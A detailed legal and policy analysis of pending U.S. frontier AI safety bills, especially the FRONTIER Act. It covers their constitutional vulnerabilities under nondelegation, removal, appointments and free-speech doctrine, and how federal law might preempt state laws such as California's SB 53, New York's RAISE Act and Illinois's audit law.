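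This is a serious weakness, because nearly all the evidence for an emergency order would come from the developer or from a verifier that sees what the developer shows it. An employee may be the only person who can reveal that a report omits a failed test. Congress could fill the gap by passing Obernolte's separate AI Whistleblower Protection Act, but the FRONTIER Act's reporting duties might then take effect before the protections did.

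### After the November elections

None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. After the Hugging Face incident, Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, pushed in September for a committee vote and for new language on containing models (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). In mid-September, Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Bills that have not passed by early January will lapse.

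Democrats will then control both chambers. Lau and colleagues put their majorities at 259 to 173 or more in the House and 56 to 44 or more in the Senate. Trahan may move ahead without Obernolte. Lieu, newly elected to the House Democratic leadership, is drafting his own bill on testing, audits and disclosure, and wants the AI Kill Switch Act passed before the session ends. More than two dozen House members from both parties have joined a new AI safety caucus, but some incoming committee leaders oppose a select panel on AI because they want to keep their committees' jurisdiction.

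Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports bipartisan support for mandatory frontier safety rules but describes their scope and timing as uncertain under divided government. Most bills need 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republican votes. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and overriding a veto would take a two-thirds vote in each chamber.

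## Constitutional limits on a licensing statute

Congress could forbid developers to release a frontier model until the Commerce Department approves it. Because such a law would name the technology, the power and the official, the major questions doctrine would not help a developer challenge it, and any remaining objections would have to be constitutional. The developer could argue that Congress gave away too much of its own power, that private companies received power that belongs to the government, that someone else must appoint or control the regulator, or that the law censors speech.

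No pending bill goes quite that far. The FRONTIER Act requires licenses for private verifiers, not models, and it lets the Secretary of Commerce stop a model only in an emergency. But it contains a standard that Congress could use to approve models. Under the House text, a developer has controlled its risks adequately when the model's expected benefits "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", taking into account the likelihood and size of each.

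### How much Congress may leave to an agency

The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, and under the nondelegation doctrine Congress may not pass that power on. It may let an agency decide how to apply a law if the law gives the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court adopted this test in 1928 and has found only two delegations that failed it, both in 1935. One let the President bar shipments of certain petroleum products without specifying when or why he should. The other let him approve "codes of fair competition" for trades, with little guidance beyond the aim of reviving the economy.

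The leading recent case is the Supreme Court's *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided in June 2025. Telephone companies must pay into a fund that subsidizes service for poor and rural customers, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Congress set no rate or cap and told the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) to collect what is "sufficient". For early 2022, the FCC set the charge at 25.2 percent of the companies' projected revenue. A nonprofit group asked the FCC to charge nothing, then sued.

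The Court upheld the scheme by six votes to three. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that "sufficient" sets a maximum as well as a minimum, because a friend who is told to order enough food for five people and sends 500 boxes of pizza has not followed instructions. Congress had also specified whom the fund serves and that the services must be essential, affordable and widely used. The FCC could update the list of services as technology changed, because those criteria stayed the same.

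A developer could argue that the FRONTIER Act's standard gives much less guidance. The bill defines catastrophic risk in detail but does not define benefits, so an official might count medical discoveries, company profits or an advantage over China. It does not specify how much of any of these would justify a one-in-a-thousand chance of an attack that kills 10,000 people. Two honest officials could reach opposite decisions from the same test results. The Court also expects more guidance when a power affects the whole economy, as a power over every frontier model arguably does.

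A nondelegation challenge to the FRONTIER Act would probably fail. The Supreme Court has accepted vaguer instructions, such as setting "just and reasonable" rates, and in 2001 it upheld a law requiring an agency to set air quality standards "requisite to protect the public health". The FRONTIER Act sets minimum levels of harm for a catastrophe and lists the kinds of incident that count. Agencies also routinely weigh harms against benefits, and the Federal Trade Commission must do so before it calls a practice unfair.

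Two smaller parts of the bill look constitutional for similar reasons. The Under Secretary running the program could raise the computing threshold only to match the models that present catastrophic risk. The bill also requires the Under Secretary to charge registration fees "sufficient to offset the expenses" of registration, and the Court has just approved the word "sufficient".

The bill is vaguer about the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. It lists the subjects the rules must cover but doesn't directly state how strict they should be. A judge would probably apply the benefits-and-risks standard from elsewhere in the bill, since courts read statutory language in context and try to uphold statutes. Congress could remove the doubt by adding a sentence that states the standard.

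The three dissenters in the FCC case, Justices Neil Gorsuch, Clarence Thomas and Samuel Alito, saw the payments as a tax and wanted Congress to set something like a rate. A safety license is not a tax, so their opinion does not show how they would vote on one. Justice Brett Kavanaugh, who joined the majority, wrote that the end of deference to agencies and the major questions doctrine had eased many of the concerns about broad delegations, and that the nondelegation doctrine has an even smaller role in national security. An analysis in the Yale Journal on Regulation concludes that the Court's interest in reviving the doctrine seems to be fading. A law that let the President block any model without setting a criterion would still resemble the petroleum law the Court struck down in 1935.

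### What private verifiers may decide

A related rule limits how much government power Congress or an agency may give to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Court struck down a law that let certain coal producers set wages and hours for the rest of the industry. The Court called this "delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the producers had interests opposed to those of the companies they would bind. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a law under which boards of coal companies proposed minimum prices and a federal agency approved, rejected or changed them.

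The telephone fund also has a private administrator, a nonprofit corporation owned by an association of carriers. It estimates costs and revenues each quarter, and the FCC uses the estimates to set the companies' payments. The challengers said that the FCC approved the figures without real review. The Supreme Court answered that it does not matter how often an agency overrules its adviser, as long as the advice has no effect without the agency's approval. The FCC also appoints the administrator's board, approves its budget and reviews its decisions afresh if anyone complains. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson doubted that the Constitution contains a separate rule against private delegation.

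Most of the FRONTIER Act fits this pattern because verifiers only assess, recommend and refer, and Commerce can have their findings checked. Verifiers must also be independent of the AI industry, whereas the coal boards in *Sunshine Anthracite* consisted of companies from the industry they helped regulate.

A developer would have a better argument against the access requirement. The bill requires it to give its verifier, on request, all the records and systems "reasonably necessary" for the assessment. This lets a private company decide what to ask for, and refusing can cost the developer up to $1 million per day. The government could reply that only the Attorney General, or a state attorney general who has joined the scheme, can sue for the penalty, and that a judge would then decide whether the request was reasonable. Those safeguards are probably enough, but the bill gives a developer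 that disagrees with its verifier no right to a fresh decision from Commerce, of the kind the FCC's rules provide.

The gap in government review would matter much more if a law required a verifier's certificate before release. A private verifier's refusal would then keep a product off the market, which is closer to the power coal producers held under the law struck down in Carter v. Carter Coal Co. (1936). Congress could address this by letting the developer appeal to a government official who decides the matter anew.

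Combining the two objections would not help a challenger. The lower court had struck down the telephone fund, reasoning that a broad grant of authority to the FCC and the FCC's reliance on a private company were unconstitutional together, even if neither was alone. The Supreme Court rejected that reasoning.

### A regulator the President can fire

For 90 years Congress could create agencies whose leaders the President could not fire over policy, which the Supreme Court had allowed for the FTC in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). In March 2025 President Trump fired two FTC commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, because their service was "inconsistent with [the] Administration's priorities". The law allowed removal only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Slaughter sued, and on June 29, 2026, the Court ruled against her six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*.

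Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the FTC "unquestionably exercises executive power", so the President must control it (Gibson Dunn, *Supreme Court Rules "Independent" Executive Agencies Unconstitutional*, 2026). The FTC issues binding rules, investigates companies, decides cases and sues in court. An agency that licensed AI models would do most of the same things. According to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey's Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026), all that remains of the 1935 *Humphrey's Executor* decision is the observation that an agency with no executive power may be exempt from presidential control.

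If Congress modeled an AI regulator on the Federal Reserve, the comparison would probably fail because a new agency would lack the Federal Reserve's history. In *Trump v. Cook*, the Supreme Court relied on the central bank's unique history when it refused to let the President immediately remove a Federal Reserve governor.

Congress has a better chance of protecting a body's members from removal by the President if the body only investigates and reports. Sidley's *The End of the Independent Agency* suggests that Congress can probably still protect the members of the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents and publishes findings. The dissenting justices, however, listed that board among the agencies whose leaders the President could now fire. If Sidley is right, Congress could create an independent board to examine biological weapons tests and publish its conclusions,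 but someone the President can dismiss would have to decide whether to hold a model.

The ruling changes little for the FRONTIER Act, because the President could always fire the Secretary of Commerce. But it rules out the main alternative for people who do not trust that arrangement. Sidley notes that agencies keep all their legal powers, but the ruling changes who controls the people using them.

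Under a licensing law, a President angry with an AI developer could tell the responsible official to deny or delay a license for its next model, and could fire an official who refused. The developer could sue, but it would have to prove the motive, and a rival could release its own model in the meantime. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, in which one court found illegal retaliation and an appeals court did not, shows why a developer might worry about this.

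The case for presidential control is that voters can punish a President for a reckless or vindictive decision but can do nothing to a commissioner with a seven-year term. Kavanaugh made a version of this argument in the FCC case. It is fairly persuasive for broad policy, such as how much risk the country should accept, but weaker for a decision about one company, which few voters will follow.

Congress can still restrain the official by requiring written findings, disclosure of evidence and prompt court review, as the FRONTIER Act partly does. It can also let a model be released if the government misses its deadline, as Representative Josh Gottheimer's American AI Security Act would. That protects an unpopular company from indefinite delay, though it could also allow the release of a dangerous model because an office was short of staff.

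The FRONTIER Act's own protection has a gap for developers that claim the Secretary is punishing them for their opinions. While a provisional order is in force, a court may hear only claims that the emergency section, or the Secretary's "structure or authority" under the act, is unconstitutional. Because these developers are objecting to one use of the power, the government could argue that they must wait for a final order.

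Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Slaughter* but pointed out that agencies' vast powers now belong to the President. He urged the Court to rely more on the nondelegation and major questions doctrines and the right to a jury trial. The FRONTIER Act is fairly safe from a jury-trial challenge because the government would collect penalties by suing in federal court rather than before administrative judges.

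### Who appoints the rule writer

The Appointments Clause requires the President to nominate, and the Senate to confirm, principal officers. Congress may let the head of a department appoint "inferior" officers. The Supreme Court generally treats officers as inferior if a Senate-confirmed official directs and supervises their work.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint, without Senate confirmation, the Under Secretary "who holds the Act's rulemaking authority", according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. A developer facing penalties under the Under Secretary's rules could argue that so powerful an official is a principal officer, who must be confirmed by the Senate, and that the rules are therefore invalid.

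The government's best precedent is *Kennedy v. Braidwood Management* (2025), about a panel of experts whose recommendations determine which preventive care insurers must cover without charge. The Court held that the panel's members were inferior officers because the health secretary could fire them at will and review the recommendations before they took effect. The FRONTIER Act does not limit the Secretary's power to fire the Under Secretary, and courts do not usually infer such limits when a statute does not state them.

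The Secretary's power to supervise the Under Secretary is less clear. The bill gives the Secretary final authority over emergency orders but has no such provision for rules or verifier licenses. A developer could argue that Congress meant the Under Secretary to make the final decision on those. The government probably has the stronger argument, since a Secretary who can fire an official can usually direct that official.

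The clause also requires Congress to establish the office by law, and *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* criticizes the bill for doing so in only one line of its definitions. One line is probably enough, but it would be odd to put years of rules at risk over these points when Senate confirmation, which Trahan's revised version includes, would settle the main one.

### Whether a model is speech

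Free speech is the hardest of the four limits to assess because courts have not decided how to classify a language model, which has something in common with both expressive works and machines. The First Amendment forbids Congress to abridge the freedom of speech. It protects books and films, but it does not protect a machine just because somebody designed it.

The closest precedents come from the 1990s, when the government treated strong encryption as a weapon. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student in mathematics, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle and wanted to publish it with an explanatory paper. Officials told him he needed an arms export license. A federal district court ruled for him in 1996, and in 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed that the licensing scheme was unconstitutional. The panel reasoned that programmers use source code to exchange ideas, and that the scheme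 gave officials almost unlimited discretion without proper safeguards. It did not extend the ruling to object code, which only machines normally read.

The Ninth Circuit withdrew the ruling to rehear the case, but the government loosened its rules in 2000 and the rehearing never took place. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit also held that source code is protected speech, but added that courts should consider what the code can do when weighing the government's reasons for regulating it.

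Later courts gave more weight to what the code does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), the Second Circuit accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was partly speech but upheld a ban on distributing it because the law targeted the program's function. Federal judges in Texas and Delaware have similarly rejected free speech challenges to restrictions on computer files for making guns.

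In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) apply these cases to AI. They think the First Amendment likely protects training algorithms, which engineers write, read and discuss, especially in universities. They think it likely does not protect model weights, which on this view resemble object code, because nobody uses trillions of numbers to tell another person something.

The opposing argument is that weights mostly produce text, unlike a file used to make a gun. A court that asks what the weights do, as in *Corley*, would find that they function to produce expression. Mark and Scher acknowledge that function and expression are harder to separate in a language model than in a building. Their conclusion about weights seems more likely than not to prevail, particularly for a model that can also operate computers, but a careful legislator would not rely on it.

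Some legal scholars expect courts to protect a model's answers as the user's speech or because listeners have a right to receive them, though not because the model has rights of its own. The Supreme Court has protected readers' access to foreign propaganda, even though its foreign writers have little claim to constitutional rights. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's death. The federal judge was not prepared, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was speech, but she allowed the company to invoke its users' right to receive it.

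### What a license for speech needs

If models are speech, a law that forbids release without permission is a prior restraint, a limit imposed before anyone has spoken. Courts distrust prior restraints more than almost any other limit on speech. To stop a particular publication, the government must show that it will "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage", the standard from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. An emergency order against one named model would resemble an order stopping a particular publication. The FRONTIER Act requires a catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", which is easier to show than certain damage.

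Licensing schemes face a more forgiving test, which comes largely from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). A theater owner had shown a film without submitting it to state censors, and the Court struck down the law because it lacked safeguards. Mark and Scher list four, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders meet them unevenly:

| Safeguard | FRONTIER Act | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Clear standards | An imminent catastrophic risk, with set levels of harm | The meaning of "imminent" |
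| Quick decision | Hearing decided within 30 days of a request; provisional order lapses after 45 days | Long for a restraint that no judge has approved |
| Court review | Expedited review of a final order | Very little review of a provisional order |
| Burden on the government | The Secretary must show "adequate evidence" at the hearing | In court, the developer must show that the order was arbitrary or unlawful |

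The bill's most serious problem is that it makes the developer sue, while *Freedman* required the censor to go to court and justify the restraint. Anthropic's draft bill would satisfy *Freedman* much more easily, because Commerce would have to persuade a judge before it could block a model.

A licensing scheme that does not depend on the content of speech may not need all these safeguards, and Mark and Scher suggest that safety tests could qualify as content-neutral because they aim at dangerous conduct. That seems doubtful for the sample duty, because a model passes or fails a test for help with biological weapons according to what its answers tell the user. A court could well call such a test content-based, and the government would then have to meet strict scrutiny by showing a compelling interest and a narrowly tailored rule.

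Preventing a biological attack is clearly a compelling interest. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court let the government bar a group from teaching peaceful conflict resolution to designated terrorist organizations, without proof that an attack was near. Mark and Scher rely on this case, but it fits imperfectly because the group knew whom it was teaching, while a developer usually does not know who will misuse its model.

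The government would find it harder to prove tailoring. Holding back a whole model also holds back millions of harmless conversations, so a judge would ask whether the developer could block the dangerous answers instead. The FRONTIER Act helps the government's case because it excludes information that is already public and lets the Secretary restrict only certain uses or require safeguards. A law that allowed only approval or refusal would be more vulnerable.

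The testing and reporting parts of the sample duty are much less vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge, because the developer can say whatever it likes while it complies. The hold is most vulnerable where the developer wants to publish its weights, as Bernstein wanted to publish his code. Export rules avoid that conflict by exempting published information, but a licensing statute meant to stop biological weapons could not do the same. Once the weights are public, no filter can reliably block the dangerous answers, so the government's reason for the hold would be strongest where the developer's claim to be speaking is also strongest.

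## Federal preemption and the powers of the states

California, New York and Illinois have enacted safety duties for frontier developers while Congress has debated them. Their laws already impose part of the sample duty. How long those laws last depends on preemption, in which federal law displaces state law because the Constitution makes federal law supreme. The Trump administration has tried to remove state AI laws without a new statute, and members of Congress have drafted several clauses that would preempt them.

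### The state laws at stake

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. Catastrophic risk includes help with biological weapons, so they must explain how they test for that danger and publish a summary of the results. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency services office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger.

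New York's RAISE Act has very similar transparency rules, sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and gives the state's Department of Financial Services some rulemaking power. Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, also requires outside audits that follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The FRONTIER Act's audit requirement uses nearly the same words.

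None of the three laws directly orders a developer to hold back a model that fails a test. New York's legislature passed a version of RAISE that banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed the ban. A developer may still be bound by its own framework if it promises to hold back a model that fails a test, but frameworks can be vague. Bullock notes that xAI complies with California's law by publishing a document that describes its practices in cursory, general terms.

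SB 53 also lets California's Office of Emergency Services designate a federal law, rule or guidance document whose incident-reporting standards are at least as strict as the state's. Developers can then satisfy the state requirement by meeting the federal standard. Because guidance qualifies, a federal agency without the power to issue binding rules could in principle set that standard. The clause covers only incident reports, not frameworks or test results.

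### How federal law displaces state law

Express preemption applies when a federal statute bars states from regulating something. Conflict preemption applies, even without such a clause, when a company cannot obey both federal and state law or when the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. Field preemption applies when federal regulation of a subject is so complete that it leaves the states no room to regulate, as with the registration of foreigners or the safety of nuclear reactors.

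Congress can also choose how far an express preemption clause goes. For example, a federal law might require one audit a year while a state requires two. If the federal law is a floor, it displaces only weaker state rules, so the developer must have two audits. If it is a ceiling, the developer needs only one.

Without a federal AI statute, a developer has little basis for arguing that federal law preempts a state AI law. No federal clause expressly preempts such laws, and Congress has not occupied the field. A developer can also publish the framework California requires without breaking any federal rule. In *Kansas v. Garcia* (2020), the Supreme Court refused to let the enforcement priorities of federal officials displace a state law, because the Constitution makes federal laws supreme, not officials' preferences.

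### Why an agency needs power before it can preempt

A valid federal regulation can displace state law just as a statute can. In 1988 the Supreme Court let the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) override New York City's stricter technical standards for cable television, because Congress had authorized the FCC to set such standards.

In *Louisiana Public Service Commission v. FCC* (1986), the Supreme Court ruled against the FCC, which had tried to make states use its method for calculating the depreciation of telephone equipment even when they set rates for calls within their own borders. Congress had denied the FCC authority over those rates. The Court held that an agency "literally has no power to act", let alone preempt state law, until Congress gives it that power.

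*Mozilla v. FCC* (2019) is closer to the AI dispute because the agency wanted to deregulate. The FCC had repealed its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favoring some traffic over others, and had reclassified broadband as a service over which it had much less power. It also forbade states to adopt stricter rules. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld most of the repeal but struck down the ban on state rules, and California kept its net neutrality law. The court reasoned that where the FCC lacks authority to regulate, it "equally lacks the power to preempt state law".

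A federal agency that cannot impose a safety duty will struggle to preempt one imposed by a state. However, Congress could let an agency preempt state rules without letting it write its own, and an agency that does have power over a subject may sometimes decide that having no rule is best.

Even the federal powers with a stronger legal basis would displace little state law. If the Commerce Department revived its reporting rule under the Defense Production Act, a developer could file one report with the federal government and another with California. Section 707 of the act protects a company from penalties for complying with an order under the act. This might help if a federal order conflicted with a state duty, but two reporting duties rarely conflict.

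### The order of December 2025

President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. Moriarty quotes its policy of a "minimally burdensome national policy framework" and its objection to a patchwork of 50 regulatory regimes. The order assigned tasks to the Justice Department, the Commerce Department, the FTC and the FCC. It could not preempt state law by itself, so each agency had to find another legal basis for preemption.

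#### The litigation task force

The order directed the Attorney General to set up a task force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The federal government can sue a state, but the task force does not change the law, so the government still has to show that the state law violates the Constitution or an existing federal law.

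The Justice Department announced the task force on January 9, 2026, and supported a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which sought to prevent algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending. Governor Jared Polis signed a milder replacement on May 14, before any court had ruled. The lawsuit and the department's support for it may have contributed to the change, though the law also had many critics in Colorado.

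Raw Story's *Trump DOJ sides with Elon Musk in fight against nudify ban* (2026) reported that in August the Justice Department filed a statement of interest supporting xAI's suit against Minnesota's ban on AI tools that "nudify" people in photographs. A statement of interest lets the government argue in a case to which it is not a party. Neither state's law is a frontier safety law.

An October 13 memorandum folded the task force into a new Super Intelligence Task Force, which took over its staff and open matters, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The new body will coordinate the department's civil suits over AI and pursue foreign agents, criminals and fraudsters who misuse the technology. One of its co-chairs, Stephen Weiss, spoke of pressing companies to maintain internal safeguards. The task force can still challenge state laws, but it must now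 balance that with other work. The department will still advise on proposals that promote innovation "without burdensome regulation", according to the memorandum as quoted in National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026).

#### Broadband money

The order also told the Commerce Department to make states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for part of the BEAD program, a $42 billion federal fund for broadband. The condition covers the money left over after states have paid for building networks, and applies only as far as federal law allows.

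Grant conditions need authorization from Congress, and the 2021 statute that created the BEAD grant program to connect homes to the internet does not mention AI. In 2025, senators tied a moratorium on state AI laws to broadband money, and the Senate struck it out by 99 votes to 1. A state could cite that vote under Justice Jackson's test from the steel seizure case, arguing that the President acted against Congress's will by imposing a similar condition. The government could fairly answer that refusing to enact a condition is different from forbidding one.

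No court appears to have ruled on the condition, and it is unclear whether any state has lost money under it. The threat of losing the funds can still influence a legislature that is counting on them.

#### The FTC's theory

The order directed the FTC to explain, within 90 days, when its ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models. The agency missed the March deadline by almost four months, voting 2 to 0 on July 1 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about distorted answers. The FTC (2026) said that a law like Colorado's "appears to coerce companies into altering the output of their AI models" and is preempted to the extent that it conflicts with federal law. Colorado had by then repealed that law (Sequeira, 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

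A developer can usually obey both a state law and the federal ban on deception by telling users about the change the state requires. The FTC accepts that truthful and prominent disclosure avoids liability, according to Mondaq's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement On AI Accuracy* (2026). This weakens the preemption theory that a state law can force a developer to deceive its users.

The document's form is another weakness, because courts give little weight to an agency's bare opinion that its statute displaces state law. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), a musician had won damages for the loss of her arm after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. The Food and Drug Administration had written in the introduction to a labeling rule that its approval of drug labels displaced state injury suits. The Supreme Court gave that view no weight and upheld her award.

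The theory would in any case barely affect the frontier AI laws, which require developers to publish information, report to regulators and submit to audits, but don't require them to change their models' answers. Even a state rule requiring models to refuse questions about pathogens would create no conflict if the models refused openly.

#### The FCC's missing statute

The FCC's task was to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws. This is the most direct attack on laws like SB 53, but it has the least statutory support. Congress gave the FCC power over communications by wire and radio. Developers deliver their models over the internet, but that alone probably does not give the FCC power over them, any more than it does over online newspapers. A federal appeals court ruled in January 2025 that the FCC may not regulate even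 broadband providers as common carriers, so its authority over a company that only sends text through their networks looks very weak. If the FCC cannot require developers to report, *Mozilla* implies that it cannot stop California from requiring them to.

The FCC does not appear to have proposed any such standard. Broadband Breakfast's late-November review of the main attempts to override state law lists the executive order, a legislative framework the White House published in March, and the FTC's proposal. It asks whether the Justice Department or the FTC's theory will produce a court ruling before Congress acts. As of early December, neither seems to have done so.

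#### Pressure without a lawsuit

The White House had more success when its Office of Intergovernmental Affairs wrote to the majority leader of Utah's Senate in February 2026 about HB 286. The bill, by Republican state representative Doug Fiefia, would have required large frontier developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. The office called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate. MultiState's *White House Campaign Against State AI Legislation Gains Momentum in 2026* (2026) counts such pressure on Republican allies among the administration's main tactics.

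A letter like this needs no statutory authority, because Utah's legislators were free to ignore it. It works poorly in states whose leaders don't depend on the President's goodwill, including the three with frontier AI laws.

### Do state laws burden interstate commerce?

The Constitution lets Congress regulate commerce among the states. Courts infer from this that a state may not unduly interfere with that commerce even when Congress has passed no law on the subject, a rule called the dormant Commerce Clause. A challenger to SB 53 could argue that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so California's rules in effect apply nationwide.

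*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) makes it hard to argue that a state law is invalid because it controls business in other states. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, wherever they were raised. Californians buy nearly all their pork from other states, so most of the cost fell on farmers elsewhere. The Supreme Court rejected the producers' argument because a great many ordinary state laws affect conduct elsewhere. The main purpose of the rule they relied on, the dormant Commerce Clause, is to stop states from favoring their own businesses.

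SB 53 treats developers in Texas and San Francisco the same, and several of the companies it burdens most are based in California. A challenger would therefore do better to rely on the older test, which asks whether a law's burden on interstate commerce clearly exceeds its local benefits. Six justices in *Ross* kept some version of that test, though the pork producers who brought the case still lost. Writing a safety framework and reporting incidents cost little compared with training a frontier model.

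A state hold would be more vulnerable to constitutional challenge. If New York barred the sale of a failed model within the state, the ban would be similar to California's restriction on pork sales, which the Supreme Court upheld in *Ross*. If it barred the developer from releasing the model anywhere, it would be regulating sales with no connection to New York, which the Court did not approve in that case.

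### Four designs for a federal clause

Congress can settle most preemption disputes by writing an express clause into the statute. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws that regulate AI models or automated decisions. The Senate turned the ban into a condition on broadband money to fit the rules for budget bills, then removed it on July 1, 2025. Republican leaders considered reviving the idea in that autumn's defense bill, as Alvarez (2025) describes in a critical history for the Center for American Progress, but that effort also failed.

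The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft from June 2026, proposed preempting some state AI laws for three years. During that time, no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. States could still regulate what happens after deployment and enforce generally applicable laws.

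No existing preemption clause uses the words "specifically regulating", and some commentators thought they reached only the frontier laws. Bullock expects judges interpreting the phrase to ask what a state law does, not how its drafters labeled it. In *National Meat Association v. Harris* (2012), the Supreme Court treated California's ban on selling certain meat as a disguised command to slaughterhouses, which federal law barred the state from issuing. On this approach, a law that a developer can realistically obey only by changing how it trains models would be preempted, even if it were written as a regulation of use. Bullock thinks the freeze would almost certainly displace Texas's ban on developing AI systems for making child sexual abuse material, and might displace some state rules on children's chatbots.

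Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act covers a narrower subject and has no end date. The House text bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits, and incident reporting. But it preserves generally applicable laws, rules for deployers and users, protections for minors, and the states' own purchasing.

The word "new" might mean obligations that a state creates after the act passes, in which case SB 53 would remain in force unchanged, or obligations beyond those in the federal act, which would make the clause a ceiling on state obligations. The clause bans enforcing such laws as well as adopting them, which points toward the second reading because it suggests that Congress had existing laws in mind. The bill does not define "new", so a court would have to decide.

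The clause is also uneven. It bars state rules on reporting "safety or security incidents" involving any AI model, although the federal reporting duty covers only frontier developers. A state could not use an AI-specific law to make a smaller company report a break-in, and the act would not require the report either. Section 9 would apparently still allow a state to ban the release of a model that failed its developer's own biological weapons test, because such a ban is not a disclosure, audit or incident reporting rule. A developer would argue, however, that the ban obstructs the federal scheme. A state licensing rule would be more vulnerable to preemption, because the clause on audits covers requirements to obtain approval before a release.

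Representative Lori Trahan's November 19 revision would replace this with a floor. A Senate draft by Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, would also preempt some state AI laws while letting states enact greater protections, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026).

To compare the four, suppose Illinois strengthened its audit law. Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, would need a state-approved auditor to repeat its biological weapons tests before each release and every six months afterwards, and to send the results to the state attorney general.

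| Federal clause | Fate of the Illinois rule | Federal audit in its place |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-year moratorium, House version | Unenforceable for ten years | None |
| Three-year freeze | The audit before release falls; the later audits have a fair chance | Licensed auditors every six months, for the largest developers |
| Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act | Probably falls, with no end date | Yearly audit for large developers, with licensed verifiers for the largest |
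| Trahan's floor | Probably stands | The bill's own audits, as a minimum |

The freeze covers only part of the rule because the draft defines development to include evaluating a model before deployment. Testing a model already on sale does not count as development, unless the developer could pass the test only by retraining the model.

A federal floor is the option most favorable to Illinois, but it could produce the most litigation because a state law may be stricter than federal law in one respect and weaker in another. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an ordinary incident is more lenient than the FRONTIER Act's 72 hours, while its 24-hour deadline for an imminent danger is stricter. A court would have to decide whether to compare the laws as a whole or one provision at a time, and whether a state-approved auditor protects the public better than a federally licensed one.

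### A ban with nothing behind it

The House moratorium would have suspended state duties without creating federal ones. *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) raises the question of whether Congress can do that. In that case, the Supreme Court struck down a 1992 federal law that barred states from authorizing sports betting, which New Jersey wanted to allow. The Court held that Congress may regulate people and companies but may not tell state legislatures what laws to pass or keep. Under *Murphy*, a preemption clause is valid only if it is best read as regulating private parties.

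Critics of a moratorium can argue that it does what the betting law did, because it is directed at the states and no federal rule for developers accompanies it.

Defenders of a moratorium on state AI laws have a good argument from Murphy v. NCAA (2018). The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 addresses the states, forbidding them to regulate airlines' prices, routes and services. The Court explained that this clause is valid because it in effect gives airlines a right to operate free of state rules on those subjects. A moratorium could likewise give developers a right to train and sell models without state interference. Congress has banned state taxes on internet access since 1998 without imposing a federal tax in their place.

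A moratorium would therefore probably survive, especially if Congress wrote it as a right of developers. The airline case differs somewhat, because *Murphy* described a right subject to certain federal constraints, and the airlines were still under federal safety regulation. Judges who disliked the moratorium could use that difference to rule against it. Section 9 and the floor are safer, because both accompany federal duties on the same companies.

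### The argument for one national rule

A developer trains a frontier model once and offers it in every state on the same day, so the strictest large state could end up setting policy for the other 49, whose voters have no say in its legislature. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, said at a panel on December 1 that the real question is whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not". *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports Schruers's example from online safety, where some laws require age checks but restrict the personal data companies would need to do them. He expects the heaviest costs to fall on small businesses, some of which might withdraw from difficult states.

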